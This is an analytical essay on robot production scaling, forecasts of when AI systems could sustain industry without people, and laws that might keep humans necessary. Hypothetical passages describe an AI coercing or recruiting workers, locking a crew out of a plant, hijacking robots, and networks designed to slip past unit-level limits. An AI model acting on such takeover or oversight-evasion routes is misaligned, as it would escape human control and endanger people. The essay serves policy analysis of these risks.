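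IRON will not help build more IRONs, either. XPENG is using factory automation to make the humanoid robot, which will start as a guide in the company's showrooms and later take on duties including inspections and handling small items. He Xiaopeng concedes that its hands are at an early stage, that it cannot work in the rain and that it suits stable, repetitive tasks. Gasgoo's *XPENG Robot Production Line Officially Activated* (2026) calls the robot's technology "fully self-developed", but even chips designed in-house have to be manufactured. The three AI chips in each IRON still need a fab, and its steel and magnesium-aluminium skeleton needs a foundry.

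*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, uses RoboFab, the factory of the American humanoid maker Agility, as its starting point. It estimates that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. About 40,000 people would build those plants, and another 40,000 to 120,000 would work in them. If each factory worker put in 2,000 hours a year, final assembly would take 8 to 24 hours of direct human labour per robot. The plan for RoboFab itself is for 500 staff to make 10,000 robots a year, which works out at 100 hours per robot on the same assumption.

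Even 100 hours of factory wages would be a small part of the roughly 640,000 yuan that UBTECH's full-size robots each brought in during the first half of 2026, based on Gasgoo's figures. If robots took over every remaining job in the assembly halls, most of the human work that goes into a robot would probably remain, in making its parts and designing it.

### Production is growing fast, and gears could slow it down

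Denain and Rivière estimate that about 16,000 humanoids were produced worldwide in 2025, and that production had been doubling every six months since 2022. They distrust the trend because it starts from a few hundred machines and because most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing rather than for work. They put production of robotic arms, which already do productive work, at about 570,000 a year, doubling about every eight years.

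They also checked which part would run out first. The scarcest is the precision reducer, a gearbox between a motor and a joint. A motor spins fast but with little turning force, and the reducer trades speed for force so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. Cameras, bearings and batteries would last longer, since the world already makes them by the billion or close to it. Dividing the world's output of reducers by the number that one fairly basic humanoid needs gives the number of robots that could be built if nobody else bought any reducers.

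| Type of reducer | Typical joint | World output per year | Needed per humanoid | Humanoids per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary | Thigh | About 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal | Elbow | About 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave | Wrist and fingers | About 12 million | About 12 | 1,000,000 |

Half a million is about thirty times the output of 2025. If production doubled every six months, it would reach that level around the middle of 2028. It would reach the limit sooner if robots had better hands. Tesla's current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators in each hand, according to Denain and Rivière, and if the industry followed it, each robot might need at least three times as many reducers. XPENG has partly moved in this direction, since 42 of IRON's 76 independent movements are in its hands.

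Reducers look much like the "vitamin parts" of the NASA studies, the few imports that a lunar factory could not make. They are much easier to make than chips, though, because their makers work to micrometres instead of nanometres and need no clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 on current plans, and they think it could grow ten- to thirtyfold if demand surged. The shortage may limit fleets for a few years, but it gives people lasting control over them only if reducer factories continue to need people.

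UBTECH sold 16,123 humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to Gasgoo, of which only 921 were full-size. The total is about as many as Denain and Rivière estimate for the whole world in 2025, but the two figures probably cover different things, since UBTECH is also known for small education and entertainment robots. The full-size machines make a better comparison. MERICS puts UBTECH's output of Walker robots in 2025 at 500, and 921 in half a year is an annual rate nearly four times as high. Output that doubles every six months also grows fourfold in a year, so UBTECH's sales are consistent with that trend, though one company's sales can't confirm it for the whole world.

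The estimate for robotic arms fits less well. 曹 reports that China's statistics office counted 635,056 industrial robots made in the country between January and July 2026, up 28.5 per cent on a year earlier. That seven-month total exceeds Denain and Rivière's estimate for the whole world in a year. The Chinese category must be wider than theirs, but at that growth rate output would double in under three years, so the older kinds of robot may be spreading faster than the study suggests.

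Denain and Rivière looked at how industry has responded to wars to judge how it might respond to a sudden need for robots. American tank output was already growing 2.6-fold a year before the Second World War mobilisation, and then grew 4.5-fold. Synthetic rubber went from almost nothing to an industry in four years. If robots become useful for most manual work at the end of 2027, they think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in the West, so construction would take up much of the first year.

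All these figures assume that ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers run the expansion. Robots that build robots would speed it up later, an effect the study leaves for future work. The study therefore forecasts how fast fleets could grow while they still depend on people.

### Cotra and Lee's forecasts

Cotra and Lee are trying to forecast something harder, which is when AI systems could keep growing their own population if all humans died. Cotra thinks AI systems will more likely than not reach that point within ten years. Lee thinks there is less than a 10 per cent chance of it within twenty. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

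Lee argues from his experience reporting on robots. Six years before the debate, he visited a university campus where Starship's delivery robots, boxes on wheels that move at four miles an hour, were bringing people lunch. They worked, and he wrote that they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. He can't say exactly why, but he suspects a mix of reliability, repair work and thin margins. He saw a similar delay at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. Its software handled 99 per cent of cases correctly years ago, but nobody could predict how long the rest would take. Once somebody has a humanoid robot with all the abilities of a person, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to make between 100 million and a billion cheap, repairable copies.

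Production alone might take less time than Lee estimates. Suppose the world reached 10 million humanoids a year at the end of 2030, the most that Denain and Rivière call plausible, and output then doubled annually. Total production would pass 100 million around the end of 2033, six years after robots became useful. Lee's range would then hold only if something other than factory capacity caused the delay.

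Lee's candidate is repair. He and Cotra both accept that manufacturing follows fairly predictable curves once it takes off, as it did for solar panels and batteries. But Lee sees a wide gap between a prototype that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a charge and breaks after a few days, and a human body that can work for decades. Repair matters because the number of robots at work depends on how long they last as well as how many factories make. Output of 10 million robots a year sustains a fleet of 100 million if each lasts ten years, but fewer than 200,000 if each lasts a week and nobody mends it.

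Robots that repair one another would change how much fleets depend on people, but the evidence for them still comes from the laboratory. At Columbia University, for example, Wyder and colleagues' magnetic-bar robot swapped a limb with a person at the controls. Swapping whole modules makes repair simple enough for a crude robot, but people still have to do the difficult work of making the modules. Similarly, a robot may well be able to replace a worn elbow motor in a humanoid before any robot can make one.

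Cotra thinks today's humanoids are limited more by their software than by their bodies. If so, the thousands that already exist would become useful as soon as better software arrived. In Cotra and Lee, Lee answers that robots can dance easily but struggle to pick something up without crushing it, because they lack anything like the touch sensors in a human hand. XPENG's chairman seems to agree with Lee about hands, at least for now, despite having a strong commercial reason to say the opposite. Lee also suggests that, with enough cheap, reliable robots, the world's machines could be given bigger knobs so that robots could work them without better hands.

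They also disagree about which robots to watch. Lee treats humanoids as the warning sign. If companies mostly build specialised machines and pay a person to move parts and fix breakdowns, automation could stall at 95 or 99 per cent of each job, because the remaining human help costs so little. He would conclude he was wrong if the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, rose rapidly. UBTECH's full-size sales rose twentyfold within a year, which is weak evidence against his view, but 921 robots is far short of the takeoff he has in mind. Cotra cares less about the shape of the robots than about whether machines of any kind take over more tasks in the AI supply chain. She also allows for a path without humanoids, in which very capable AI systems direct laboratory research towards tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves.

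### What the people in a chip factory know

Lee's example of what is hardest to automate is the tacit knowledge, or unwritten know-how, of chip fab workers. He says in Cotra and Lee that thousands of people in Taiwan each look after something very specific, such as the settings that keep one particular machine from going wrong.

Cotra's reply that companies will train AI systems on this knowledge depends on whether doing so would be profitable. When the moderator, Clara Collier, pressed Lee on this, he wasn't sure it would be. He assumes that fabs have already automated most of their routine work and keep people for when a machine needs fixing. Replacing those people would save their salaries but might not make a fab run much faster. Cotra answers that the gain would come from having more fabs. She expects demand for AI chips to exceed the capacity that TSMC, the leading contract manufacturer,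 is building, so anything that makes new fabs easier to staff would be worth a great deal.

Lee agrees that more fabs would be profitable, but he suspects that companies don't build them in America because they lack the expertise that is hard to write down. I think this supports Cotra's side as much as his own, because the harder it is to pass that knowledge between people, the more a company would pay for a machine that had it.

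Other parts of the supply chain attract less investment. Collier asked who would bother to automate production of the thousands of obscure components that chips and power plants also need. I think this is the more serious problem for a ten-year forecast, and Cotra and Lee answer it differently. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do this work, so that nobody has to design a robot for each neglected job. She points out that programmers automated arithmetic and chess one at a time, but conversation, essays and coding all arrived together once companies trained models on a broad enough range of material. She expects physical work to go the same way. Lee expects companies to keep hiring people for whatever is left over.

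The last essential task machines learn may be the least profitable one. In Lee's world of 99 per cent automation, machines could therefore keep depending on people for decades, even without a law requiring it. In Cotra's world, a general robot that could do the profitable jobs might also be able to do the unprofitable ones, and the dependence could end before anyone tried to end it.

### How few people would be too few?

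Full self-sufficiency is a late milestone, and Cotra thinks an earlier, weaker one will probably matter more for policy. In Cotra and Lee, she asks how many people a population of AI systems needs and whether those people have to be experts. The difference between a million people and a thousand matters greatly to her because she worries about coerced workers and willing defectors.

Much of the worry is that an AI that needs fewer people could recruit or coerce them more easily. To find 5,000 willing helpers among eight billion people, it would have to win over about one person in 1.6 million. To find 10 million, it would need one in 800, all with the right skills and living in the right places. Coercion also gets harder as numbers grow. A few thousand captives could live on one guarded site, but millions of workers have families, can stop work together and can sabotage what they run, and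 feeding and housing them takes more workers.

The skill of the workers matters as well as their number. Cotra imagines people doing unskilled physical work while wearing head cameras and earpieces through which an AI tells them what to do. Such workers are interchangeable, so losing any one of them would hardly matter. Lee thinks this arrangement could be technically possible a decade or more before robots can do everything at a reasonable cost, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

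But he doubts that a thousand people would be nearly enough. In Cotra and Lee he first suggests tens of millions, then says he doesn't know whether the answer is millions or hundreds of millions. His reason is that the work is spread around the world. Somebody has to climb telephone poles to replace cables, crawl under floors to connect them, and be at a particular mine in Chile when the equipment there needs human help. Robots might do 99 per cent of each job, but no single colony of workers could reach all the places where people would have to do the remaining 1 per cent.

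A hypothetical network with 20,000 sites, each needing one person on hand at all hours, would need 84,000 people, even if they had only ten minutes of work a day. A week has 168 hours, so filling one post takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each. The total depends on the number of sites that need someone present, so making the robots twice as good would reduce it only if some sites no longer needed anyone.

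If each site instead holds enough spare parts and spare machines to wait a week for help, and one travelling technician can visit ten sites a week, 2,000 people can look after the whole network. The sites and faults are unchanged, but the total has fallen from a number that fits Lee's argument to one that fits Cotra's. Buffer stocks therefore also reduce the number of people a network needs while its supplies continue.

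The number of sites is also open to dispute. Lee counts the jobs in "a modern civilization", with all its products, while Cotra asks about an AI population of reasonable size and the millions of machine bodies that sustain it. Such a population would have no use for most farms, clothing factories or hospitals, except to support whatever workers it kept. It might also choose simpler designs that need fewer materials, like the simpler of NASA's lunar factories, and so do without some of the mines. Lee's estimate seems right for the current economy but is less convincing for a stripped-down one that an AI had planned around a shortage of people.

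Neither of them has the data to settle the matter, so it would also be unwise to pick a number of people and treat everything above it as safe. Ten thousand people spread across a hundred countries could be harder to coerce than a hundred thousand in one industrial city. A few dozen irreplaceable specialists have more power to stop a network by refusing to work than a large workforce following instructions through an earpiece, but the specialists are also easier to kidnap.

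### Fast growth with people still in it

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note from the research organisation Forethought, presents the workers with cameras and earpieces more cheerfully, as the first stage of a great expansion in physical production. The note, which its authors call rough, considers what happens to industry once AI systems can do most mental work but robots cannot yet do most physical work.

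In the "AI-directed human labour" stage, AI watches each worker through a phone camera and microphone, gives advice on the spot, reorganises factories and coordinates large projects. This needs almost no new hardware, so it could begin before capable robots exist. Forethought estimates that ordinary workers could become about twice as productive, and firms about three times as productive, by coming closer to today's best. The number of manual workers might also double as office workers who had lost their jobs to AI moved into manual work. These factors multiply to twelve, which Forethought rounds down to about ten.

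On those figures the economy would make ten times as many physical goods, including robots and chips, and would employ more manual workers than ever. Each unit of output would take about a sixth of the human work it takes now, a change that an official would miss by checking only whether people still did the work. More importantly, the AI would acquire the engineers' knowledge that AI Impacts counts as a safeguard. After some years of AI direction, production might still depend on the workers' manual labour but no longer on their expertise. Their cameras would also have recorded much of what a robot needs to learn.

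The second stage begins when robots can replace people in manual work. Growth then depends on how long robots, factories and machines take to double their own stock. The world's stock of robots last doubled in six years. Forethought uses two methods to estimate how quickly it might double with today's physical technology and plenty of AI to direct the robots.

One estimate compares the value factories add each year with the value of their physical capital. American manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so it would need about two years to produce as much value as its capital is worth. (The note gives both totals in billions, evidently a slip for trillions, but the ratio is the same.) Better direction by AI might cut this time to between a half and a quarter, and Forethought's final estimate is roughly a year or less.

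The other estimate starts from wages. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night and matched the most productive people might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000 to build, it would pay for itself in five months. But a fleet that doubled in five months would need new factories built in weeks, and hurried construction is expensive. Allowing for this, Forethought estimates that the fleet would double in one to two years. Cheap AI labour to design and manage the factories might halve that time.

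The note is inconsistent about the doubling time, which it puts on the order of a year in one place and a few years in another. Both methods also work in dollars, which assumes that a dollar's worth of any machine can help make a dollar's worth of any other. A real network also has to double its reducers, fabs and mines, and it can double only as fast as the slowest of them. The parts list of Denain and Rivière is therefore a better guide to the early years, although their forecast keeps people in charge throughout.

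Growth could also speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Based on experience in other industries, Forethought expects the robot population to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. If it took three doublings, and each of the first three lasted a year, the first eightfold increase would take three years, the next eighteen months and the one after that nine months. Shortages of energy or materials would eventually slow this down.

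Like Metzger and colleagues, Forethought expects a whole set of factories to reproduce together, and doubts that individual robots will copy themselves.

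## What can rules on single machines and single plants achieve?

Unit-level rules judge each machine or plant by itself. Their main attraction is that an inspector can examine a robot, read its serial number and switch it off, which nobody can do with a supply chain. Many of the inspectors and legal powers that such rules need already exist. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, sets health and safety requirements for most machines that companies sell or put into use in the EU, including robots.

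Under the Regulation, someone is responsible for every machine. Manufacturers must mark it with their name, postal address and an identifier such as a serial number. They must assess its risks beforehand, keep the technical file for at least ten years and hand over source code if an authority needs it to check compliance. A company that builds machines only for its own use has the same duties. This would matter for self-sufficiency, because robot factories could supply one another for years without selling a robot to anyone outside.

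National authorities can order a manufacturer to correct a dangerous machine and, if that fails, withdraw it from the market or recall it. They can do this even if the machine meets every written requirement. A legislature that wanted to stop robots from repairing themselves could add a limit on self-repair to those requirements and have the same authorities enforce it. Inspectors could probably test in an afternoon whether a robot can change its own battery or motor. They would not have to find out who supplies whom or estimate how long a network could run on its stores.

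Breaches of these rules can also be stopped with little disruption. An inspector can shut down one illegal robot or repair depot and leave its neighbours running, whereas an order against a whole network could cut off electricity to people who have done nothing wrong.

### RAND's limits on robots

Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, propose limits of this kind for the United States in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (2025). Their main concern is that a hostile state, a criminal group or an AI with aims of its own could hijack robots that people already have in their homes, streets and workplaces. In one scenario, robots, driverless vehicles and drones carry explosives to the oil and gas tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, while other vehicles block the roads and railways. About a million people live or work in the area, and the ports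 handle a third of the country's container shipping.

The robots that worry them most can move around, handle objects skilfully and carry enough computing power to run artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. The combination matters more than any one part, because a hijacked robot with all three could act on its own almost anywhere. An arm bolted to a bench cannot leave it, a delivery cart can do little when it arrives, and a mobile, skilful robot that relies on a distant computer loses its intelligence when somebody cuts the connection.

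Vermeer and colleagues expect such robots to be very useful, so they do not want to ban them all. They prefer specialised robots and restrictions that depend on where a robot works. A robot vacuum cleaner would be acceptable in most homes and offices, might need extra rules on a military base, and would not be allowed in the Oval Office. They would ban armed, generally capable robots running AGI from all civilian use.

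Their preference for specialised robots comes from the computer security principle of least functionality: a system should have only the functions its job requires. A robot that never needs to pick things up should have no hands, and one that lifts only light parts should not have motors strong enough to lift a car. The manufacturer would have to justify every extra capability to a regulator. They point out that a hacked vacuum cleaner can do much less harm than a hacked humanoid.

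They concede that nearly all, and perhaps all, broad restrictions on combinations of capabilities would harm economic competitiveness. The abilities that make a robot useful to its owner also make it useful to a hijacker, so a legislature cannot remove the danger without losing some of the benefit. A ban would also be hard to enforce. Some manufacturers would ignore it, others would follow its wording but defeat its purpose, and inspectors might struggle to check so many robots.

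If the law capped the computing power inside a robot, a designer could put the computer in its charging dock or in a cart that follows it around. If the law banned mobile robots with skilled hands, a mobile robot could carry a stationary one that had the hands. The duty to justify each capability would help, because the regulator could ask what the cart was for, but the regulator would need the time and expertise to judge thousands of answers.

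### Which limits would keep people necessary?

Vermeer and colleagues say little about the self-sufficiency of robots. They warn that America could become dependent on Chinese robot makers, if China comes to dominate the industry, and on robots themselves. After a large attack, the country might lack trained people to repair its infrastructure because robots had taken over much of the work. Some of their example policies would still affect whether a network of plants and fleets could do without people.

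| Proposed limit | Effect on hijacking | Likely effect on self-sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| No AGI in robot controllers | Leaves less intelligence on board to misuse | Small, because AGI elsewhere could still plan the work |
| No AGI-built controllers without human approval | Makes mass reprogramming harder | Possibly large, if robots cannot run unapproved software |
| Software updates only by cable at authorised stations | Slows an attack | Small, if robots can run the stations |
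| Remote human control and safe shutdown | Helps people regain control | None on the need for people, though they could stop the robots |
| Lower speed, reach and strength | Reduces the damage | Raises the number of robots a job takes |
| Zones that robots may not enter | Protects sensitive sites | Large, if an essential plant lies inside the zone |

The ban on AGI in controllers could serve one of the two aims without serving the other. Vermeer and colleagues would allow an AGI to generate a narrow control program for a robot, as long as the AGI itself was not installed in the robot. The ban could make hijacking less dangerous, but machines would still do the physical work and most of the thinking behind it.

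Requiring human approval for each new controller would come closer to preserving robots' dependence on people, because no robot could learn a new job without a person. But approval takes seconds, so a few hundred people could approve software for millions of robots. Ajeya Cotra's concern about small groups of coerced workers or willing defectors would apply to such a group.

RAND's paper suggests no-go zones for sites where a hijacked robot could do great damage. A legislature could also draw one around a plant that the rest of industry cannot do without, so that people would have to do the work inside. This would keep the wider network dependent on people only if no plant outside the zone could do the same job. An inspector could not tell whether that was true by looking at the protected plant.

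RAND's preference for specialised robots may be the most interesting of its ideas here, because it could affect whether general-purpose robots take over the last obscure jobs, as Cotra expects, or companies keep paying people to do them, as Timothy Lee expects. If the law discouraged general-purpose robots, each of those jobs would again need a specially designed robot, and Lee's forecast would become more likely. But this effect would last only while specialised robots were expensive to design, and capable AI could make designing them much cheaper.

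### Machines, assemblies and plants in European law

European machinery law has had to define where one machine ends and another begins, and it generally doesn't treat a whole plant as one machine. The Machinery Regulation defines machinery, roughly, as linked parts, at least one of which moves, joined for a specific application and driven by something other than direct human or animal effort. Mahler, a law professor in Oslo, notes in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* (2024) that this covers most robots, although the Regulation never uses the word "robot". A humanoid that lacks only the software for its intended job also counts as machinery.

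Many industrial robots leave the factory as "partly completed machinery", which cannot perform a specific application by itself. The European Commission's 2024 guide to the previous law explains that an industrial robot usually has no particular job until somebody builds it into a larger machine. Whoever does so becomes the manufacturer of the finished machine and must assess its risks. It would be sensible to apply a unit-level limit at this point, since the firm that gives an arm a gripper and a program knows whether the arm will pack biscuits or repair other robots. This would work less well for a general-purpose robot, because its owner can change its job long after the sale.

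The Regulation also treats several machines as one if they serve the same end and are "arranged and controlled so that they function as an integral whole". The European Commission guide sets three conditions for such an assembly. The machines must have a common function, such as making one product. They must also share a control system and affect one another's operation directly enough to need a joint risk assessment. A packaging machine and a labelling machine can qualify together, and so can a production line. A plant with several lines does not qualify, even if a single production control system runs them all.

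The *Interpretation paper on assemblies of machinery* (2011), from Germany's Federal Ministry of Labour and Social Affairs, treats machines as an assembly only if a fault in one can create a hazard at another, so that making one safe means dealing with them all. Steelworks, power stations and chemical plants usually have close production links but no safety link of this kind across the whole site. A shared emergency stop does not by itself turn separate machines into an assembly.

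This test leaves out the supply links that would hold a self-sufficient network together, because the law groups machines by the harm they can do to people nearby. If a steelworks stopped, the robot factory it supplies would run out of steel, but nobody at the factory would get hurt. If robots took over the repair shop in the three-plant network described earlier, all three plants could become independent of people without forming an assembly in the legal sense.

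The guide interprets the 2006 Machinery Directive, which the Regulation replaces, but the definition of an assembly is almost unchanged. A version for the Regulation was still being prepared in April 2026, according to the minutes of the Commission's machinery expert group, MEG (2026). The Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. The EU amended it in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, but the date has not moved, according to *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out*, a briefing from the testing company Intertek.

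The amendment will move the main technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines from the EU's general AI Act into the Machinery Regulation, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a note from a French organisation that follows workplace safety. These requirements concern AI that performs a safety function. Under the recitals of the Omnibus, AI intended solely for automation or efficiency does not perform one. An AI system that takes over a repair crew's work would therefore not become high-risk just because the plant no longer needed the crew.

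The Regulation does not cover some equipment that a self-sufficient network would need, such as mine winding gear, most road vehicles, seagoing ships and machines built for the military, though other laws cover some of it. More fundamentally, the Regulation's purpose is to protect health and safety. Inspectors could recall a robot because it might crush somebody's hand, but not because it helped industry to run without people.

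### People in the control room

American nuclear law goes further than European machinery law in requiring people to be present. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule 10 CFR 50.54(m) sets minimum crews for power reactors. A site with one operating reactor must have at least two licensed senior operators and two licensed operators on every shift. While the reactor is running, a senior operator must always be in the control room, and a second licensed person must be at the controls.

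An inspector can check this plant-level duty by opening a door. The duty also creates about 17 full-time jobs at a single-reactor site, because each of the four posts needs about 4.2 workers to be staffed around the clock.

But the rule guarantees only that people are present, not that the reactor depends on them. If the whole crew walked out, the owner would be breaking the law, but the reactor would go on producing power until a fault, an automatic safety system or a shortage of fuel shut it down. Most of the people the plant physically depends on are elsewhere, replacing pumps, testing valves and changing the fuel. The rule requires a licensed supervisor when fuel in the core is moved, but it does not reserve maintenance in general for people.

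Having a crew on site still has some value, because they can notice something odd, refuse an instruction and shut the reactor down, as long as the controls respond to them. If the plant needs the crew, they have power even when they are away, because production eventually stops without them. An AI that no longer feared the regulator could lock the crew out of a fully automated plant and lose nothing, but if only the crew knew how to keep the turbines working, locking them out would eventually halt production.

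The minimum-crew table in 50.54(m) ends at three reactors. The Commission has since accepted a plan by NuScale, an American designer of small reactors, to run up to twelve from one control room with fewer licensed operators than the table requires for three. Part 53, the rules for advanced reactors that the Commission proposed in October 2024, would go further. Developers would base their staffing on an analysis of what people have to do, and licensing requirements for operators would be lighter at plants where safety does not depend on their actions.

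This makes sense for a safety regulator, since a reactor that cools itself is safer than one that relies on a tired operator. A law meant to keep people necessary would have the opposite aim. It could require the crew to stay as automation improved, but their presence would then become a formality. Or it could forbid designers to make the crew unnecessary, which would sacrifice some safety to preserve dependence on people.

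The Machinery Regulation sets a looser duty for autonomous mobile machines. Where relevant, they must have a "supervisory function" that lets a person remotely receive alerts and stop the machine, start it or move it to safety. The machine must be unable to operate when this function is not active. This automatic stop makes the duty stronger in one respect than the nuclear rule.

However, the condition is met as long as the function is on, even if nobody is watching continuously. The Regulation defines the surveillance as "non permanent" and, as Mahler points out, does not specify when human supervision is required or how companies should staff it. One person might supervise hundreds of robots. If an AI system could keep the connection open and answer the alerts, the robots could not detect that the person had gone.

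### When every robot passes and the fleet does not need people

Suppose a network depends on 200 essential physical tasks, and the law lets each model of robot perform no more than five. Forty models could cover all 200 tasks. Each model would comply with the law, and RAND would probably prefer any of them to a humanoid. If the robots could also make and repair one another, and machines did the planning, the network would not need people.

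A general-purpose humanoid that could do 150 of the tasks would fail the same inspection, even if it only ever picked fruit alone on a farm and relied on a human mechanic for repairs. The law would ban this robot, which does nothing to sustain itself or other machines, but allow a group of forty robots that together do all the tasks needed to sustain themselves.

A rule that only forbade robots to build or repair their own kind would have a similar problem. A manufacturer could design two models that repair each other. Inspectors could respond by forbidding robots to repair any robot, but then they would have to decide whether a machine that grinds bearings or winds motors is repairing robots. That depends on where the bearings and motors go, not on the machine itself.

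The difficulty is greater for plants than for single machines. A rule against self-sufficient plants would forbid something that hardly anyone wants to build, because specialised factories that buy from one another are cheaper. Almost every plant in a self-sufficient network would already comply. The plants closest to breaking the rule might be remote mines with their own generators, workshops and large stores of spares, but even these would stop without chips and tyres from elsewhere.

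Requiring every plant to employ people would close this gap, since combining plants would not remove any workers. Compliance would be simple to inspect, and the number of workers would rise with the number of sites. But the requirement would preserve jobs more reliably than it would preserve dependence on people, for the same reason as in the control room, and it would burden thousands of plants that no network relies on.

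### What unit limits could still delay

Unit-level rules still have some use despite these objections, because working around the rules makes a network harder to build and run. Forty specialised models of robot need forty designs, forty sets of spares and many more kinds of part than one general-purpose model. A small site may also have too little work to keep specialised robots busy.

A simple calculation shows how much this could slow a network's growth. Suppose a general-purpose robot does 8,000 hours of useful work a year, and building another takes 8,000 hours of robot work, including the work in mines and fabs. A fleet that only built robots could double in a year if none wore out. Now suppose a limit on tasks means that each site needs four specialised robots in place of one general-purpose robot, and each has work for only a quarter of the time. If each takes as much work to build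 as a general-purpose robot, the fleet grows by a quarter each year and takes about three years to double. Growing from 10,000 robots to 10 million would take about 31 years instead of ten.

The same limit would hardly affect the fleet's ability to maintain itself. A robot that works a quarter of the time also wears out more slowly. If it can do 25,000 hours of work before it is beyond repair, it still does about three times the work needed to build its replacement. Unit limits could therefore delay a large self-sufficient network by decades but have almost no effect on a small one.

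The delay would probably be shorter in practice, because large factories can keep specialised machines busy all day, and such machines often do their one job faster than a humanoid would. A limit on tasks would mainly burden small, scattered sites that need a little of many kinds of work, which are also the places where Lee expects people to remain useful longest. A network under such a limit would have reason to abandon those sites where it could and concentrate its work in fewer, larger plants, though inspectors would at least find those plants easier to spot.

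## What would a rule on the whole network restrict?

A system-level rule would restrict some feature of the network itself, such as its size, its location, the connections between its stages or the tasks its machines may do.

The restriction that the US Federal Communications Commission announced in 2026 on new Chinese-made humanoids and advanced mobile robots does none of these. In the commentary *GrayMatter Robotics CEO*, Kabir (2026), the head of an American robotics company, ranks it among the country's most significant industrial policy decisions in years. But the restriction depends on where a robot comes from, so it would not affect a self-sufficient network of American robots.

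| Design | What officials measure | Who answers for a breach | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on stock or growth | Robots built and in use | Permit holders, and governments to one another | A network under the cap may still be self-sufficient |
| Confinement to zones | Where automated plants are and what passes their gates | Plant operators and the host government | A zone may contain every stage |
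| Ban on joining stages | Handovers without a person | The firms on both sides of the handover | The person's role becomes a formality |
| Reserved step | Who does one essential task | The firms that sell or buy that task | Machines use another method |

### Plan A's cap on robots

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year scenario from July 2026, contains a detailed proposal for a cap. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group headed by Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development so that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group calls the scenario a recommendation rather than a prediction in *AI 2040*, the post that announced it.

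By the early 2030s, industry in the scenario is growing so fast that the countries in the deal, known as the Consortium, agree to limit its growth. They confine AI-enabled industry to special economic zones, monitor the zones much as they monitor data centres, and let total production of robots and computing power grow no more than fourfold a year. The American cap for 2032 is 80 million robots, about one for every four people, and computing power equal to 5 billion Nvidia H100 chips. Companies need a permit for each robot and can trade permits. Factories could build more robots than the permits allow, and demand is so strong that each permit costs about $200,000.

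Some summaries describe a limit of one doubling a year rather than two. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says that the countries "effectively limit growth to about one doubling a year" by capping computing power and robots. He is talking about economic growth, so the two figures probably describe different things. The scenario's economy grows by about 85 per cent a year in 2032–33, just under one doubling, while production of robots and chips can double twice a year.

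Growth also slows later in the scenario. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, quotes a supplement in which the world's stock of computing power multiplies by about 5 each year from 2030 to 2033, but by only 1.3 to 2 each year from 2034 to 2040. So the fourfold limit is best read as a ceiling on robot and chip production in the early 2030s.

The cap is meant to keep growth from upsetting the balance between countries. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who helped write the scenario, gives an example. If America's economy grew by 150 per cent a year and China's by 100 per cent, America's would grow ninefold relative to China's in ten years, and America could crush its rival. The cap does not require the economy to keep needing people's work, and by 2036–37 only 8 per cent of Americans in the scenario have jobs.

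A fourfold limit would hardly restrict today's industry. Even humanoid production has been growing only at about that rate, and Denain and Rivière found that production across all kinds of robot takes about three years to double. The limit would matter if robots took over building robots. Forethought thinks the amount of physical labour could eventually double in days or weeks.

Even then, a cap this high would do little to prevent self-sufficiency. If America started with 80 million robots and quadrupled its fleet every year, it would have more than 100 million in two months and more than a billion in under two years. Timothy Lee expects the whole world to take 10 to 20 years to make that many humanoids.

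A legislature could set the cap far lower, but nobody knows how small a self-sufficient network can be. In Metzger and colleagues' rough model of lunar industry, the smaller version makes everything it needs with only 60 humanoid robots. A cap low enough to exclude such a network would also ban most unrelated robots.

The permit price would slow growth by making robots a worse investment. With a $200,000 permit, the $100,000 robot in Forethought's estimate would pay for itself in 15 months instead of five. Owners would still buy robots and put them wherever the machines earned the most. Nothing suggests that this would be where the network most depends on human work.

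### What counts as a robot, and who gets how many?

Governments would have to agree on what counts as a robot before they could cap the number. In March 2026, an industry executive told Semafor that President Trump could not immediately impose a tariff on Chinese humanoids because they had no import classification code of their own. A new code would solve that problem for humanoids but not for the rest of a network. In the dark factory in Shenyang, machining centres and rail-guided carts do the work. The plant would need no permits under a cap that covered only humanoids, but each cart might need a $200,000 permit if the cap covered every powered machine.

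Expensive permits would also change the design of robots. A company could mount eight arms on one body, or connect a whole workshop to one controller, and call the result a single robot. Officials could count arms, motors or hours of work instead of robots, but they would then have to compare a slow, strong machine with a quick, delicate one.

Countries would also have to divide the total. One reviewer, who largely endorses Plan A, expects the robot cap to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate because no formula looks fair to both sides. A per-person limit would shrink China's lead in robots, and the United States would object to a limit based on existing fleets because it would preserve that lead. He also worries that the cap could divide American politics, with Democrats wanting a low limit to protect jobs and Republicans wanting a high one to create wealth.

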